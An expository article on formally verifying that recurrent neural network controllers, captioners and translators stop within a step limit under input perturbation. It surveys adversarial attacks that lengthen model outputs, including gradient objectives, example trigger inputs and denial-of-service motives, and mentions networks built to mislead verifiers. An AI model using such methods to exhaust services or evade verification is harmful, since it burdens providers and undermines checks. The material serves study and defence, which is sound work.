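# Verifying that recurrent neural network controllers terminate under input perturbation

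## What is a recurrent controller, and what does it mean for it to terminate?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks to translate sentences, caption pictures and steer simulated machines. In many of these uses the network is a recurrent controller, meaning that its output at one step determines what happens at the next, including whether there is a next step. The controller terminates on an input if the run eventually reaches a stop signal, the event that ends it. Verifying termination means proving that the stop signal arrives in time for every input in a specified set, including inputs that were never tested.

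### The loop

The hidden state is a list of numbers, h_t at step t. A simple recurrent network computes it as

h_t = ReLU(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

where x_t is the input at step t, W_x and W_h are matrices of weights that come out of training, and b is a vector of constants. The state usually starts at zero. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others alone, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A second linear map, o_t = W_o h_t + b_o, turns the state into scores, one for each thing the controller could do next. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the same equations with a general activation function in place of ReLU. The ReLU version suits exact proof because its graph consists of two straight pieces.

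The controller then takes the option with the highest score, the argmax. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, trained a network of this kind to balance a pendulum. It produces two scores and pushes one way if the first is higher and the other way if the second is. The chosen output, or its consequence, becomes the next input. In a network that writes text, every word has an embedding, a fixed vector that stands for it, and the embedding of the word just chosen becomes x_(t+1).

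This process is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same run. But when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the state can change which one the argmax selects. A different vector then goes back into the controller, and the rest of the run can be quite different.

A small change in input can prevent a controller from terminating, as a toy example shows. The controller has one hidden unit and two outputs, "go" and "stop". Its state follows h_t = ReLU(2h_(t−1) + x_t), starting from zero. The first input is some number x, and each choice of "go" makes the next input −1. The score of "go" is always 2.5 and the score of "stop" is h_t, so the controller stops once h_t exceeds 2.5. With x = 1.1, the state goes through 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and the controller stops at the fifth step. With x = 0.9, the state goes through 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, then falls to 0 and stays there,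 so the controller never stops.

### Three ways for a run to end

The most familiar stop signal is the end-of-sequence token in the vocabulary of a decoder, the part of a translation or captioning system that writes the output. The run ends when that token gets the highest score. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the central study of termination under perturbation, uses a small captioner of this type. Its pictures show one to three handwritten digits side by side. An image network condenses the picture into a vector, which serves as the decoder's first input. The decoder then writes the digits from left to right, feeding each one back in, and should emit the end token after the last. A picture of a 6 and a 1 should give "6", "1", end. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this result, because the end token is scored like any other output and has to outscore every digit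 at the right step.

Other networks take a variable number of internal steps before they output anything. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a halting unit, an extra sigmoid output between 0 and 1. The network sums these values over its steps and stops once the sum reaches 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01 in the experiments. Halting values of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 sum to 1.00, so the network stops at the third step. If the third value were 0.28, the sum would be 0.98, below the threshold of 0.99, and the network would take a fourth step.

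Graves noted that a network with no penalty for computation tends to run for as long as it can, and therefore added a time penalty to training, with a hard cap on steps as a safeguard. The penalty encourages shorter runs but does not rule out any length. Penalizing time can also fail to shorten runs. When Graves penalized the *expected* number of steps instead, training produced networks whose first halting value was just below the threshold and whose later values stayed at zero until the step where they halted. These networks ran for many steps while incurring almost no penalty.

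Learned halting has come back in looped language models, which pass a text through the same block of layers several times instead of through a taller stack. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a model that loops up to four times. After loop t, an exit gate gives the probability λ_t of exiting there if the model has not already exited. The probability of having exited by loop n is 1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_n) for every loop before the last, where it becomes 1. The model stops at the first loop where this cumulative probability reaches a chosen threshold q. For example, gate values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 give cumulative probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.8 stops the model at the third loop.

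*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) found that Ouro's released code does not follow this rule. The code always runs all four loops and uses the gate only to choose which loop's result to read. A proof about the gate would therefore establish which result the code returns, but not how long it runs.

The audio module in *AdaLoop* (Lee and Qi, 2026) follows Graves's design more closely. It stops when its halting values sum to 1, or after eight passes at most. On one base model, it averages 3.8 passes. In one benchmark, it averages 5.7 passes on questions about the sound itself, such as which of two voices is higher, and 2.6 on questions about content. About 4% of items use all eight passes, and the cap rather than the halting unit may have ended some of those runs.

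Here too, the reported behaviour does not quite match the formula. A sigmoid stays below 1, so without Graves's small ε a single pass should never be enough to stop, as *LT2* (2026) explains in adopting his rule for another looped model. Yet Lee and Qi report single-pass runs on 9.3% of items. Numerical rounding may be the reason. Whatever the cause, a proof about termination has to start from the stopping rule as it runs in practice.

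The stopping rule doesn't have to be trained, either. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) found that stopping when the model's prediction looks confident enough often works as well as a learned gate, or better. All these looped models use attention layers, which makes them much harder to analyze exactly than the ReLU network above.

For an agent, the stop signal comes from outside the network. The agent's action changes its surroundings, which supply the next observation, and the run ends when the surroundings reach a goal state. Marzari and Marchesini trained recurrent agents to cross a grid from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one, past obstacles. The agent sees only the adjacent cells, so it has to rely on its hidden state for everything else. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025)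 asked whether a pendulum controller always eventually swings the free end up to a height of at least 1 − ε, for values of ε from 0.15 down to 0.01. Failure can be hard to spot in such cases, because an agent that goes round in circles may never make a move that looks wrong by itself.

### When a run goes on too long

Wang and colleagues give two practical reasons to care about output length. The first is wasted computation. A company that offers a model over the internet pays for every step, so anyone who can find inputs that provoke very long outputs can tie up its machines in a denial-of-service attack. The second is that downstream software may expect an output of a certain size and break on a longer one. Both concerns call for a step limit, K, within which the controller must stop, not just a guarantee that it stops eventually.

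An input that looks normal can still make a neural network fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph that an image classifier labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence, and a second version, differing by at most 0.0078 in each pixel, that the same classifier labels a race car with equal confidence. A small change like this is called an input perturbation. It can make a classifier give the wrong label, or make a controller stop late or never stop. The perturbation radius, δ, is the largest change considered. For an image, this usually means that all the pixels may change at once, each by up to δ in either direction.

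### Testing and proof

One way to check a controller is to look for a counterexample, a permitted input on which it is still running after K steps. A single counterexample disproves the claim that the controller always stops in time, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tried 10,000 random alterations of each test picture, and also ran a search that adjusted the picture step by step to try to make the output longer.

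A large random test cannot prove the property, because it samples finitely many points from a continuum and will probably miss a small enough region of counterexamples. In the toy controller, with x between 1.0 and 1.2 and a limit of 20 steps, about 14 inputs in a million overrun the limit, so 10,000 random draws would find none of them about 87% of the time.

Kohli and colleagues describe a less artificial case. Their agents matched human performance on average at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes. Random sampling almost never turned up a maze with a high failure rate, but a directed search found some, and these stayed just as hard for the agents after the researchers removed many of the walls. Directed search is the better test, but it can also miss counterexamples.

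A proof covers all permitted inputs at once. How far a proof method can be trusted depends on its soundness and completeness. A method is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always answers "unknown" is sound. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A method that is both sound and complete is *exact*.

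Akintunde and colleagues built an exact procedure for their pendulum agent, using a simplified mathematical model of the pendulum. They handled several time steps together by unrolling the recurrent network, which means copying it once per step and having each copy pass its state to the next. The result is an ordinary network of fixed depth. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) also explains this technique. When a property fails, their tool returns a run that violates it, which an engineer can use. In one such run, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes the same way three times in a row, and the pendulum tips just past the permitted angle. The main weakness of exact methods is how long they can take.

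The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and pushes the range through the network. Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. The original inputs are 1 and then 2, and each may shift by up to 1, so the first lies in [0, 2] and the second in [1, 3]. Starting from zero, the state after one step is

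h_1 = ReLU(0 + [0, 2]) = [0, 2]

and after two steps it is

h_2 = ReLU([0, 2] + [1, 3]) = ReLU([1, 5]) = [1, 5].

The output is always at least 1. If the property requires a positive output, these two lines prove that the property holds for infinitely many input pairs. The ReLU changed nothing here because no range included negative values; it would have turned a range of [−1, 5] into [0, 5].

The same calculation can prove termination. Suppose that x in the toy controller can be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3. While the controller keeps choosing "go", the state must lie in [1.1, 1.3], then [1.2, 1.6], [1.4, 2.2], [1.8, 3.4] and [2.6, 5.8]. For some of these inputs, the controller stops at the fourth step. Any run that reaches the fifth step has a "stop" score of at least 2.6 against 2.5 for "go", so it ends there.

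Intervals take little computation, but they don't track how one number depends on another. If two units hold the same value between 0 and 2, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and returns [−2, 2]. Such errors can only make a range too wide, so the method is sound but incomplete. The "stop" score may be higher than the "go" score on every permitted input while their computed ranges still overlap, in which case the method is inconclusive. In a recurrent network, the widened range feeds into the next step, where it can widen again.

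## How is termination under perturbation written as a formal property?

Wang and colleagues write the property in one line:

for every x′ in S, ℓ(x′) ≤ K

S is the set of permitted inputs, K is the step limit, and ℓ(x′) is the output length, the number of steps the controller takes on input x′. All three need exact definitions, because an error of one step can make a true statement false.

### Counting the steps

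The definition assumes greedy decoding (the highest-score rule from the previous section), so each input has exactly one run. If a run never reaches the stop signal, ℓ(x′) = ∞, which is larger than any K.

From here on, step numbers start at 1, and the step that produces the stop signal counts towards the output length. A captioner that writes "6", "1", end has an output length of 3, and the toy controller started at x = 1.1 has an output length of 5. In a counterexample, the controller continues at every step from 1 to K.

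Wang and colleagues are less consistent. They number outputs from 0, which gives the same caption a length of 2, the number of digits. But to find violations, they unroll the network for K steps and look for an input on which another token outscores the end token at every step. Under their numbering, such an input has a length of *at least* K, while the property forbids only lengths *above* K. When K = 2, the caption "6", "1", end satisfies the property because its length is 2, but the check would report it as a counterexample because the end token is outscored at both of the first two steps. Counting the stop step in the length removes the mismatch, and a limit of n digits then becomes K = n + 1.

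### The permitted inputs

For images, Wang and colleagues let every pixel move by up to δ:

S(x, δ) = all images x′ with pixels in [−1, 1] and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ δ for every pixel i

Geometrically, this is a box around the original image x, with one dimension per pixel. The handwritten digit images are 28 by 112 pixels, so the box has 3,136 dimensions. The limits of the pixel range cut off part of the box, so a pixel already at −1 can only increase.

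The full range has a width of 2, so δ = 0.1 is 5% of it. In an image file with 256 grey levels, neighbouring levels are about 0.0078 apart. Wang and colleagues tested two radii smaller than this, 0.001 and 0.005, and within either one the original is the only image such a file could store. The property is still meaningful at these radii because the network accepts any real number as a pixel value, but it is stricter than a user of such files would need.

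For sentences, δ is a fraction between 0 and 1:

S(x, δ) = all sentences of n tokens that differ from x in at most ⌈δn⌉ positions

The brackets mean rounding up. With ten tokens and δ = 0.3, an attacker may replace three tokens but can't insert or delete any. The translation model in the study has a vocabulary of 36,548 tokens, so this allows about 6 × 10^15 sentences. Because of the rounding, any δ above zero permits at least one replacement. At δ = 1, the set contains every sentence of the same length. The definition doesn't require replacements to preserve meaning or grammar, so a "small" perturbation, which changes few positions, may completely change what the sentence means.

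Both sets surround one original input, so a proof for one picture does not carry over to the next.

### The continue margin

Output length is awkward to work with, since it is a whole number that jumps. The scores behind it are easier. Define the continue margin at step t as the highest score of any non-stop output minus the score of the stop output:

m_t(x′) = max over z ≠ stop of o_t[z], minus o_t[stop]

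The controller continues when the margin is positive. An input is therefore a counterexample exactly when m_1(x′), …, m_K(x′) are all positive, or in other words when the smallest of them is. Checking the whole set becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise, over x′ in S, the smallest of m_1(x′), …, m_K(x′)

A counterexample exists if the maximum is positive, and none exists if it is negative. Wang and colleagues pass the problem in this form to a mixed-integer solver. An unrolled network also computes scores for steps after the run has ended, but these cannot create a false counterexample, because the minimum already includes the step where the stop output had the highest score.

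In the toy controller, "go" scores 2.5 and "stop" scores h_t, so the margin is 2.5 − h_t. Starting from x = 1.1, the margins are 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.1. The smallest of the first four is 0.7, which is positive, so this input violates a limit of K = 4. It satisfies K = 5 because the fifth margin is negative.

Wang and colleagues do not cover a maximum of exactly zero, where the stop output ties with its best rival. Here, the stop output wins such ties by convention, and this choice can change the length. With x = 1.375, the toy controller's state goes through 1.375, 1.75 and 2.5, so the third step is a tie. If "stop" wins, the length is 3. If "go" wins, the state rises to 4 and the length is 4. Software usually picks whichever tied output comes first in its list. If that is not the stop output, a maximum of zero proves nothing about the code. Ties between two non-stop outputs also matter,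 because the winner affects every later step.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can have much the same effect on a real machine, because computers round the result of each addition and the rounded total depends on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models with greedy decoding on the same problems under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the standard deviation of output length for a given problem averaged about 9,190 tokens in a common 16-bit number format. In 32-bit arithmetic it was zero on those problems and about 139 tokens on a second set of mathematics problems. At one point where two runs diverged, the top two words had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026)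 describes how batching alone can change which word is chosen. Fast software picks the order of summation according to the shape of the computation, so a prompt may get a different answer in a batch than by itself.

A captioner that writes three digits has far fewer chances to meet a near-tie than these models, which make thousands of choices per answer. Still, ℓ(x′) is a function of the input alone only if the property also fixes the arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the machine's operations, and these networks misled every verifier tested. A network not designed to deceive is a milder case, but it has the same gap between real-number proofs and rounded computation. One safeguard is to require a stop margin below some −η, with η larger than the possible rounding error. Rounding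 can also flip an earlier choice between two digits, so every earlier choice needs a similar margin.

### Properties that are easy to confuse

The property at the start of this section requires a single bound K on ℓ(x′) for all of S. A weaker property requires only that ℓ(x′) be finite for every x′, so the inputs may have no common bound. If S contains the inputs greater than 1 and at most 1.2, the toy controller satisfies only the weaker property. While the controller continues, the state's distance from 1 doubles at every step, so every run ends. But an input one millionth above 1 takes 22 steps and an input one billionth above 1 takes 32, and the number of steps grows without bound as the input approaches 1, so no single K works for all of S.

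Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi warn in *From Liveness to Promptness* that system designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", although "eventually" does not imply a bound. Their example is a machine with three states. Suppose a light is on in the first state, off in the second and on again in the third, where the machine remains. The machine may stay in the first state for any number of steps. In every run the light is eventually on for good, but a long enough wait in the first state can delay that moment beyond any fixed limit.

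Another version bases the limit on the correct answer, so if a picture shows n digits, the captioner must stop by step n + 1. Wang and colleagues verified this version, but their attacks on the same captioner looked for outputs longer than its *original* output. The captioner labels 91.2% of test pictures correctly, and on the rest the two limits can differ. If it outputs "3", "3" for a picture of a single 3, it already exceeds the correct length without any perturbation, but an attack succeeds only if it makes the output even longer.

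Most verification research on recurrent networks checks a different property, that the output stays the same. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) is typical. It takes an input sequence of fixed length and checks that the top label does not change. If a controller's output sequence does not change, neither does its length, so this property is sufficient for termination if the original run was short enough. It is not necessary, because a captioner whose output changes from "6", "1" to "6", "7" still produces a sequence of the same length. A bound on length also does not guarantee quality, since a controller that always stops at the first step satisfies the bound for every K.

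### Stopping within K steps and stopping eventually

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about whole runs. To ordinary logic it adds operators such as "next", for the following step, and "eventually", for some step from now on. Let *stop* be true once the controller has stopped. Termination without a limit is then

eventually *stop*

and termination within K steps is

*stop* or next (*stop* or next (*stop* or …))

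with *stop* written K times. The controller satisfies either formula if its runs from all inputs in S do.

The two formulas belong to different classes, safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a safety property as one where every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. They treat all runs as infinite by letting a finished run repeat its last state forever. "Stop within K steps" is a safety property, because a run that has continued K times has broken it, whatever comes next. "Eventually stop" is a liveness property, because however long a run has lasted, the stop signal could still arrive at the next step. Watching a controller run for a million steps can refute a limit of a million, but not eventual termination. Lamport,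 in *Liveness*, likewise classes the claim that something happens in less than a billion years as a safety property.

Lamport adds that an observer who knows the algorithm may be able to infer more. Started at x = 0.9, the toy controller has state 0 at the fifth step and again at the sixth. The next state depends only on the current one, so the state will stay 0 forever. An observer can therefore refute termination from the finite run and the network's equations, but not from the list of choices alone. Hosseini and colleagues search for such repeated states in agents, where the state of the surroundings must repeat too. This test misses runs that go on forever without exactly repeating a state.

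The distinction affects which tools apply. VNN-LIB, a widely used language for passing questions to network verifiers, cannot quantify over steps, so each query concerns a fixed number of network evaluations. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge several copies into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) allows several applications of the same network in one query. It also has the query declare its number types, which helps with the rounding problem above. A query can express a limit of K steps as K applications of the network, but "eventually stop" would need infinitely many. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for their agents, an algorithm can always decide the bounded property, but no algorithm can decide the unbounded one in general.

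### When one limit serves every input

Suppose the controller stops on every input in S. If S is finite, as the set of permitted sentences is, a common K exists because one of the runs is the longest. A common K also exists if the controller is a deterministic machine with finitely many states, since a run longer than the number of states would repeat a state and never end. A controller on a real computer is such a machine, but 32 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers have 2^1024 possible states, which is too large a limit to be useful.

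A different argument works for images made of real numbers. In *Bounding the Escape Time of a Linear Dynamical System*, D'Costa, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2022) study points that move by repeated multiplication with a fixed matrix. If every point of a closed and bounded set eventually leaves it, then there is one time by which every point has left at least once. A similar result holds for controllers. The statement and proof below are this reference's own.

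We assume that S is closed and bounded, and that as long as the controller's choices stay the same, its scores vary continuously with the input, as they do in a ReLU network. We also assume that the controller stops on every input in S, and that a single output has the highest score at every step up to and including the stop.

*Conclusion.* There is a K such that ℓ(x′) ≤ K for every x′ in S.

*Proof.* Take any input x′ in S and let t be its output length. At each of its t steps, the winning output leads the runner-up by a positive amount. The scores are continuous, so each lead stays positive for all inputs close enough to x′. There are only t leads to preserve, so one small ball around x′ preserves all of them. An input in this ball makes the same first choice as x′, therefore receives the same feedback, therefore makes the same second choice, and so on until it stops at step t. The inputs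 that stop by step t thus form an open set within S. Call it U_t. Every input stops eventually, so the sets U_1, U_2, U_3, … together cover S. Any collection of open sets that covers a closed and bounded set contains a finite number of sets that already cover it. Let K be the largest index among these. Since each U_t contains the ones before it, U_K is the whole of S. ∎

The assumption about ties is strong because an image box is connected, so the controller's choices can't change from one part of it to another without a tie somewhere between. If there are no ties, every image in the box gives the same output sequence, and K is the length of the original run.

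A more useful version follows every tied output, so each tie creates a fork. If every branch stops for every input in S, then the branches from an input x′ form a tree with finitely many forks at each step and no endless branch. By Kőnig's lemma, such a tree has a longest branch. An output that is neither selected nor tied at x′ is also not selected at inputs close to x′, so runs from those inputs follow branches of the same tree and take no more steps than its longest branch. The covering argument then works as before.

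A common K may not exist even if the branch selected by the tie-breaking rule always stops. For example, the toy controller's scores can be changed so that its continue margin is the smaller of h_t − 1 and 2.5 − h_t, with S the closed interval from 1 to 1.2. At x = 1 the first step is a tie, which "stop" wins. For inputs slightly above 1 the controller continues, and the closer the input is to 1, the longer it takes to stop. The controller stops on every input in S, and S is closed and bounded, but there is no common K. The argument fails because of the other branch at x = 1, where "go" wins the tie and the state stays at 1 forever.

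Even where a common K exists, the proof does not give its value. D'Costa and colleagues do compute an explicit limit for their linear systems. It is doubly exponential in the number of dimensions, and they give examples that need a limit of that order.

### Repeated perturbations and random choices

So far the perturbation has happened only once, before the first step. This suits an image captioner, which receives the image once and then only its own previous outputs. A controller that takes a new measurement at every step may have a new error each time. *POPQORN* (2019), a method for measuring the robustness of recurrent networks, lets the input at each time step vary anywhere within its own ball of radius ε. The termination property must then hold for every sequence of permitted errors. If the environment is also uncertain, as it is for the agents of Hosseini and colleagues, the property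 must hold for every path the environment allows.

At the same radius, whether the controller always terminates can depend on whether only the first input or every input can change. Consider the toy controller started at x = 1.1 with δ = 0.05. If only the first input can change, the worst case is 1.05, and the controller stops at the sixth step. If each later input, normally −1, can also change by up to 0.05, an adversary can choose 1.05 first and −1.05 every time after that. The state then stays at 2 × 1.05 − 1.05 = 1.05, so the controller never stops.

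Random choices change the property in another way. Many text generators draw each token at random, using the probabilities that the network assigns. The output length then varies between runs on the same input, and without a hard cap no K can hold for all of them. As Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, point out, the usual softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the end token can always lose the draw once more. A workable property has to limit the probability of a long run:

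for every x′ in S, the probability that ℓ(x′) > K is at most p

A weaker termination property requires only that an endless run has probability zero. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, assumes either this property or a maximum response length, because otherwise the probabilities of all complete responses might not add up to 1.

Welleck and colleagues prove that endless runs have probability zero if the hidden state stays within fixed bounds. The end token then has at least some probability ξ > 0 at every step, so the chance of still running after K steps is at most (1 − ξ)^K. With ξ = 0.01, 459 steps bring this below 1%. A ReLU state can grow without limit, so the result does not cover every ReLU controller. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a looser condition, under which the stop probability may shrink over time provided that its lower bounds at successive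 steps add up to infinity. The average output length can then be infinite. For example, if the stop probability at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of still running after T steps is 1/(T + 1), which falls to zero too slowly for the average to be finite.

A recurrent network that terminates under sampling may not terminate under greedy decoding. Welleck and colleagues construct a network in which the end token is always the least probable token, but its probability stays above a fixed positive minimum. Ordinary sampling from this network stops with probability 1. Greedy decoding never stops, and neither does sampling from only the k most probable tokens, even if k excludes just one token.

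## Can small changes to an input keep a network running?

Small changes to an input can keep many networks running, but finding such a change depends as much on the search as on the network. Researchers call this search an attack, even when the person running it means no harm.

### A substitute for output length

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how a small change in each pixel would affect some score. The standard method, projected gradient descent, moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps the attack, pulls back any pixel that has left its permitted range, and repeats. The method doesn't work on output length, because length is a whole number. In the toy controller, ℓ(x) is 5 for every x from 1.09375 up to just below 1.1875. The slope is zero inside that interval and undefined at its ends, where the length jumps.

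Wang and colleagues therefore work on the scores behind the length. Suppose the controller currently takes k steps on the input x′, including the step where it stops. Written with the continue margins m_t, their proxy objective is

J(x′) = max(−m_1(x′), −ε) + … + max(−m_k(x′), −ε)

and the attack makes J as small as possible. The first k − 1 margins are already positive, and the last one is not. The constant ε > 0 clips each term: once the margin at a step exceeds ε, raising it further earns nothing, so the attack turns to the steps where the end token is still close to winning. When the last margin becomes positive the output grows, and each new step adds a term to the sum.

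At x = 1.1, the toy controller's margins are 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.1. With ε = 0.5, the first four terms of J are at their floor of −0.5 and the fifth is 0.1, so J = −1.9 and only the fifth term has a nonzero slope. The state at step 5 is 16x − 15, so lowering x by 0.01 lowers the state from 2.6 to 2.44, and the controller continues to a sixth step. The attack can extend the run to at most six steps with δ = 0.05, but with δ = 0.1 it can reach x = 1, where the state stays at 1 and the controller never stops.

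J is only a stand-in for length. It was well below zero at x = 1.1 even though the controller stopped there. A counterexample needs every margin to be positive, and a sum can hide one that isn't. An attacker therefore has to run the network on each candidate to see how long the output is. For a captioner, the gradient reflects how the picture affects later steps through the hidden state, but not the effect of feeding back a different word, because that word stays the same until another scores higher.

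Attacks on text need an extra step because words cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Wang and colleagues replace each attacked word with a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjust the distributions using gradients, and then sample words from them.

### Attacks on three networks

Wang and colleagues first attacked the small digit captioner, which has a recurrent ReLU decoder. They perturbed 100 pictures at six radii, once by random search and once with 10,000 gradient steps per picture. Neither method lengthened any output at δ = 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. Longer outputs appeared at larger radii, up to the maximum tested of 0.5. At δ = 0.1, a picture captioned "6", "1" became "6", "1", "1". At δ = 0.25, a picture of a single 3 produced four digits, "3", "3", "5", "3", although the network's training pictures contained at most three.

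Show-and-Tell, the second target, writes English captions for photographs. Its decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its state it keeps at each step. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 photographs at δ = 0.5, which lets every pixel move by a quarter of its full range in either direction. One photograph produced a 25-word output, and no other output exceeded 20 words, the length of the longest training caption.

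The third target was a German-English translator built from four-layer LSTMs, with an attention mechanism that lets the decoder look back at the source sentence. Its translations of the 100 chosen sentences normally stayed within 75 tokens. Random search tried 10,000 alterations of each sentence, or a million in all, at each of three values of δ:

| Share of tokens replaced (δ) | Outputs over 100 tokens, per million random trials |
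|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 3 |

Random sampling found fewer long outputs as δ grew, but the set of sentences permitted at δ = 1 can't be safer than the set at δ = 0.3, because it contains all of the same sentences and more. Gradient search, by contrast, seldom succeeded at the two smaller values of δ, but at δ = 1 about 10% of its attacks produced more than 100 tokens.

The long translations often end in repetition. The nonsense input "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat" makes the translator write "ICEcat" hundreds of times before it outputs the end token. Other outputs end in strings of question marks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a decoder that has just written several question marks can get stuck in the same state, much as the toy controller does at zero.

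Their abstract describes outputs "50 times longer than the input" in a passage about the gradient-based method, but the figure fits a result from random search, which found a 312-token output for a six-token sentence, or 52 times the input. The most extreme case from gradient search was 575 tokens from three, about 192 times. Neither ratio measures how much longer the output became, because that requires the length of the ordinary translation. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, raise this objection to a more recent attack that reported an input-to-output ratio of 286.7.

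### A robust network or a weak attack?

The attack may have failed on Show-and-Tell because the captioner is hard to keep running or because the attack was too weak. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's strong bias towards the captions it learned and to saturated gates in the LSTM. The bias suggests that the network is robust, but saturation fits either explanation. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, and a saturated one sits near 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. Small changes then barely move the gate, which is a kind of robustness. But the gradient through the gate also nearly vanishes, so it gives a gradient attack almost no information about how to find a larger change that would flip the gate.

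The evidence that the attack was weak is clearer for the translator. In one variant, Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the altered tokens be real words and allowed any vectors in their place. Every attempt then produced more than 500 tokens. This shows that some inputs make the decoder produce very long outputs, and that the restriction to real words had limited the attack. It doesn't show that a sentence could have the same effect, because no sentence contains those vectors.

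Wang and colleagues developed their verification method to answer such questions, but they applied it only to the digit captioner. It proved the property at small radii and often ran out of time at larger ones. For Show-and-Tell, the best available evidence comes from other attacks on similar networks.

In *NICGSlowDown*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked four image captioning models that use recurrent decoders with attention. Their objective lowers the score of the end token at every step, as before, and also lowers the scores of the words currently chosen. Lowering the scores of the chosen words addresses the gap in the gradient described above, because a new word changes what the decoder does next. They capped captions at 60 tokens and limited either the combined size of the change over all pixels or the largest change in any one pixel.

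| Decoder | Training pictures | Increase in steps, combined limit | Increase in steps, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Flickr8k | 484% | 354% |
| Plain recurrent | Flickr8k | 481% | 271% |
| LSTM | MS-COCO | 434% | 380% |
| Plain recurrent | MS-COCO | 409% | 115% |

A ten-token caption that grows by 484% has 58 tokens, so the cap may well have lowered some of these figures. The per-pixel changes averaged about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to δ = 0.08 on Wang and colleagues' scale, or about a sixth of the radius at which Show-and-Tell barely changed.

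The third row is the closest comparison, since Show-and-Tell is also an LSTM captioner trained on MS-COCO. An LSTM decoder alone is evidently no protection. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues used captions of up to 53 tokens, which would make their networks less likely to stop early. They also counted any increase in length, whereas the Show-and-Tell result counts only outputs above 20 words, so it would miss a caption that grew from 8 words to 18. Neither study ran the newer attack on the older network, so that network's robustness to it is unknown.

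Chen and colleagues also tested two standard methods for making a captioner give wrong captions, which changed the number of steps by between −6% and +87%, and random noise, which changed it by at most 8%. A developer who tested these captioners only for accuracy, or only with noise, could easily have concluded that their output length was stable. The lengthening attack, by contrast, also cut a standard measure of caption quality by between 69% and 100%.

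### Translators and language models

Most later studies attack transformers, which have largely replaced recurrent networks for text. A transformer applies attention to all the tokens so far instead of carrying a fixed-size hidden state from step to step. It still generates text in the same loop as a recurrent network, so its output length is defined in the same way.

*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested nine transformers, most of them translators. Changing one character or token increased the average response time by 325% to 3,244%, depending on the model, and response time depends mainly on the number of steps. In one case, inserting the letter "b" into a German word raised the time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. Inserting a letter is a very small change by any ordinary standard, but it can change how many tokens a word is split into, so the new input may fall outside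 the perturbation set for sentences, which fixes the number of tokens.

These runs could go on for so long because the caps were high. Feng and colleagues checked the settings of 20,543 public models and found that about 63% allowed more than 300 tokens. They also measured some 13 million English sentences translated from French in United Nations documents. Half had a length of 24 or less, and the longest reached 97. But lowering the cap can cut off translations. In the Chinese-Russian part of the same collection, a cap of 42 would cut off about half of them.

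Gu and colleagues point out that if an attack reaches the cap, the reported multiple depends largely on the ratio of the cap to the network's ordinary output length. If a network normally writes 20 tokens, the same attack can make it run 15 times as long under a cap of 300 and 30 times as long under a cap of 600.

Similar attacks work on images given to large vision-language models, which combine an image network with a transformer that writes text. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) reports that changes too small for a person to notice made outputs 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet, across four models. Here the perturbation is small, as in the formal property.

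Other attacks compose a whole prompt, so they show what a model can do on some input but not how it responds to small changes to an ordinary one. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes prompts that drove six base models and seven fine-tuned ones to their length limits, using about 2 to 13 times the usual computation per query. According to Gu and colleagues, the outputs typically filled more than 90% of the permitted length when the attacker could inspect the model. Prompts made on a base model still produced outputs 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal length on its fine-tuned relatives.

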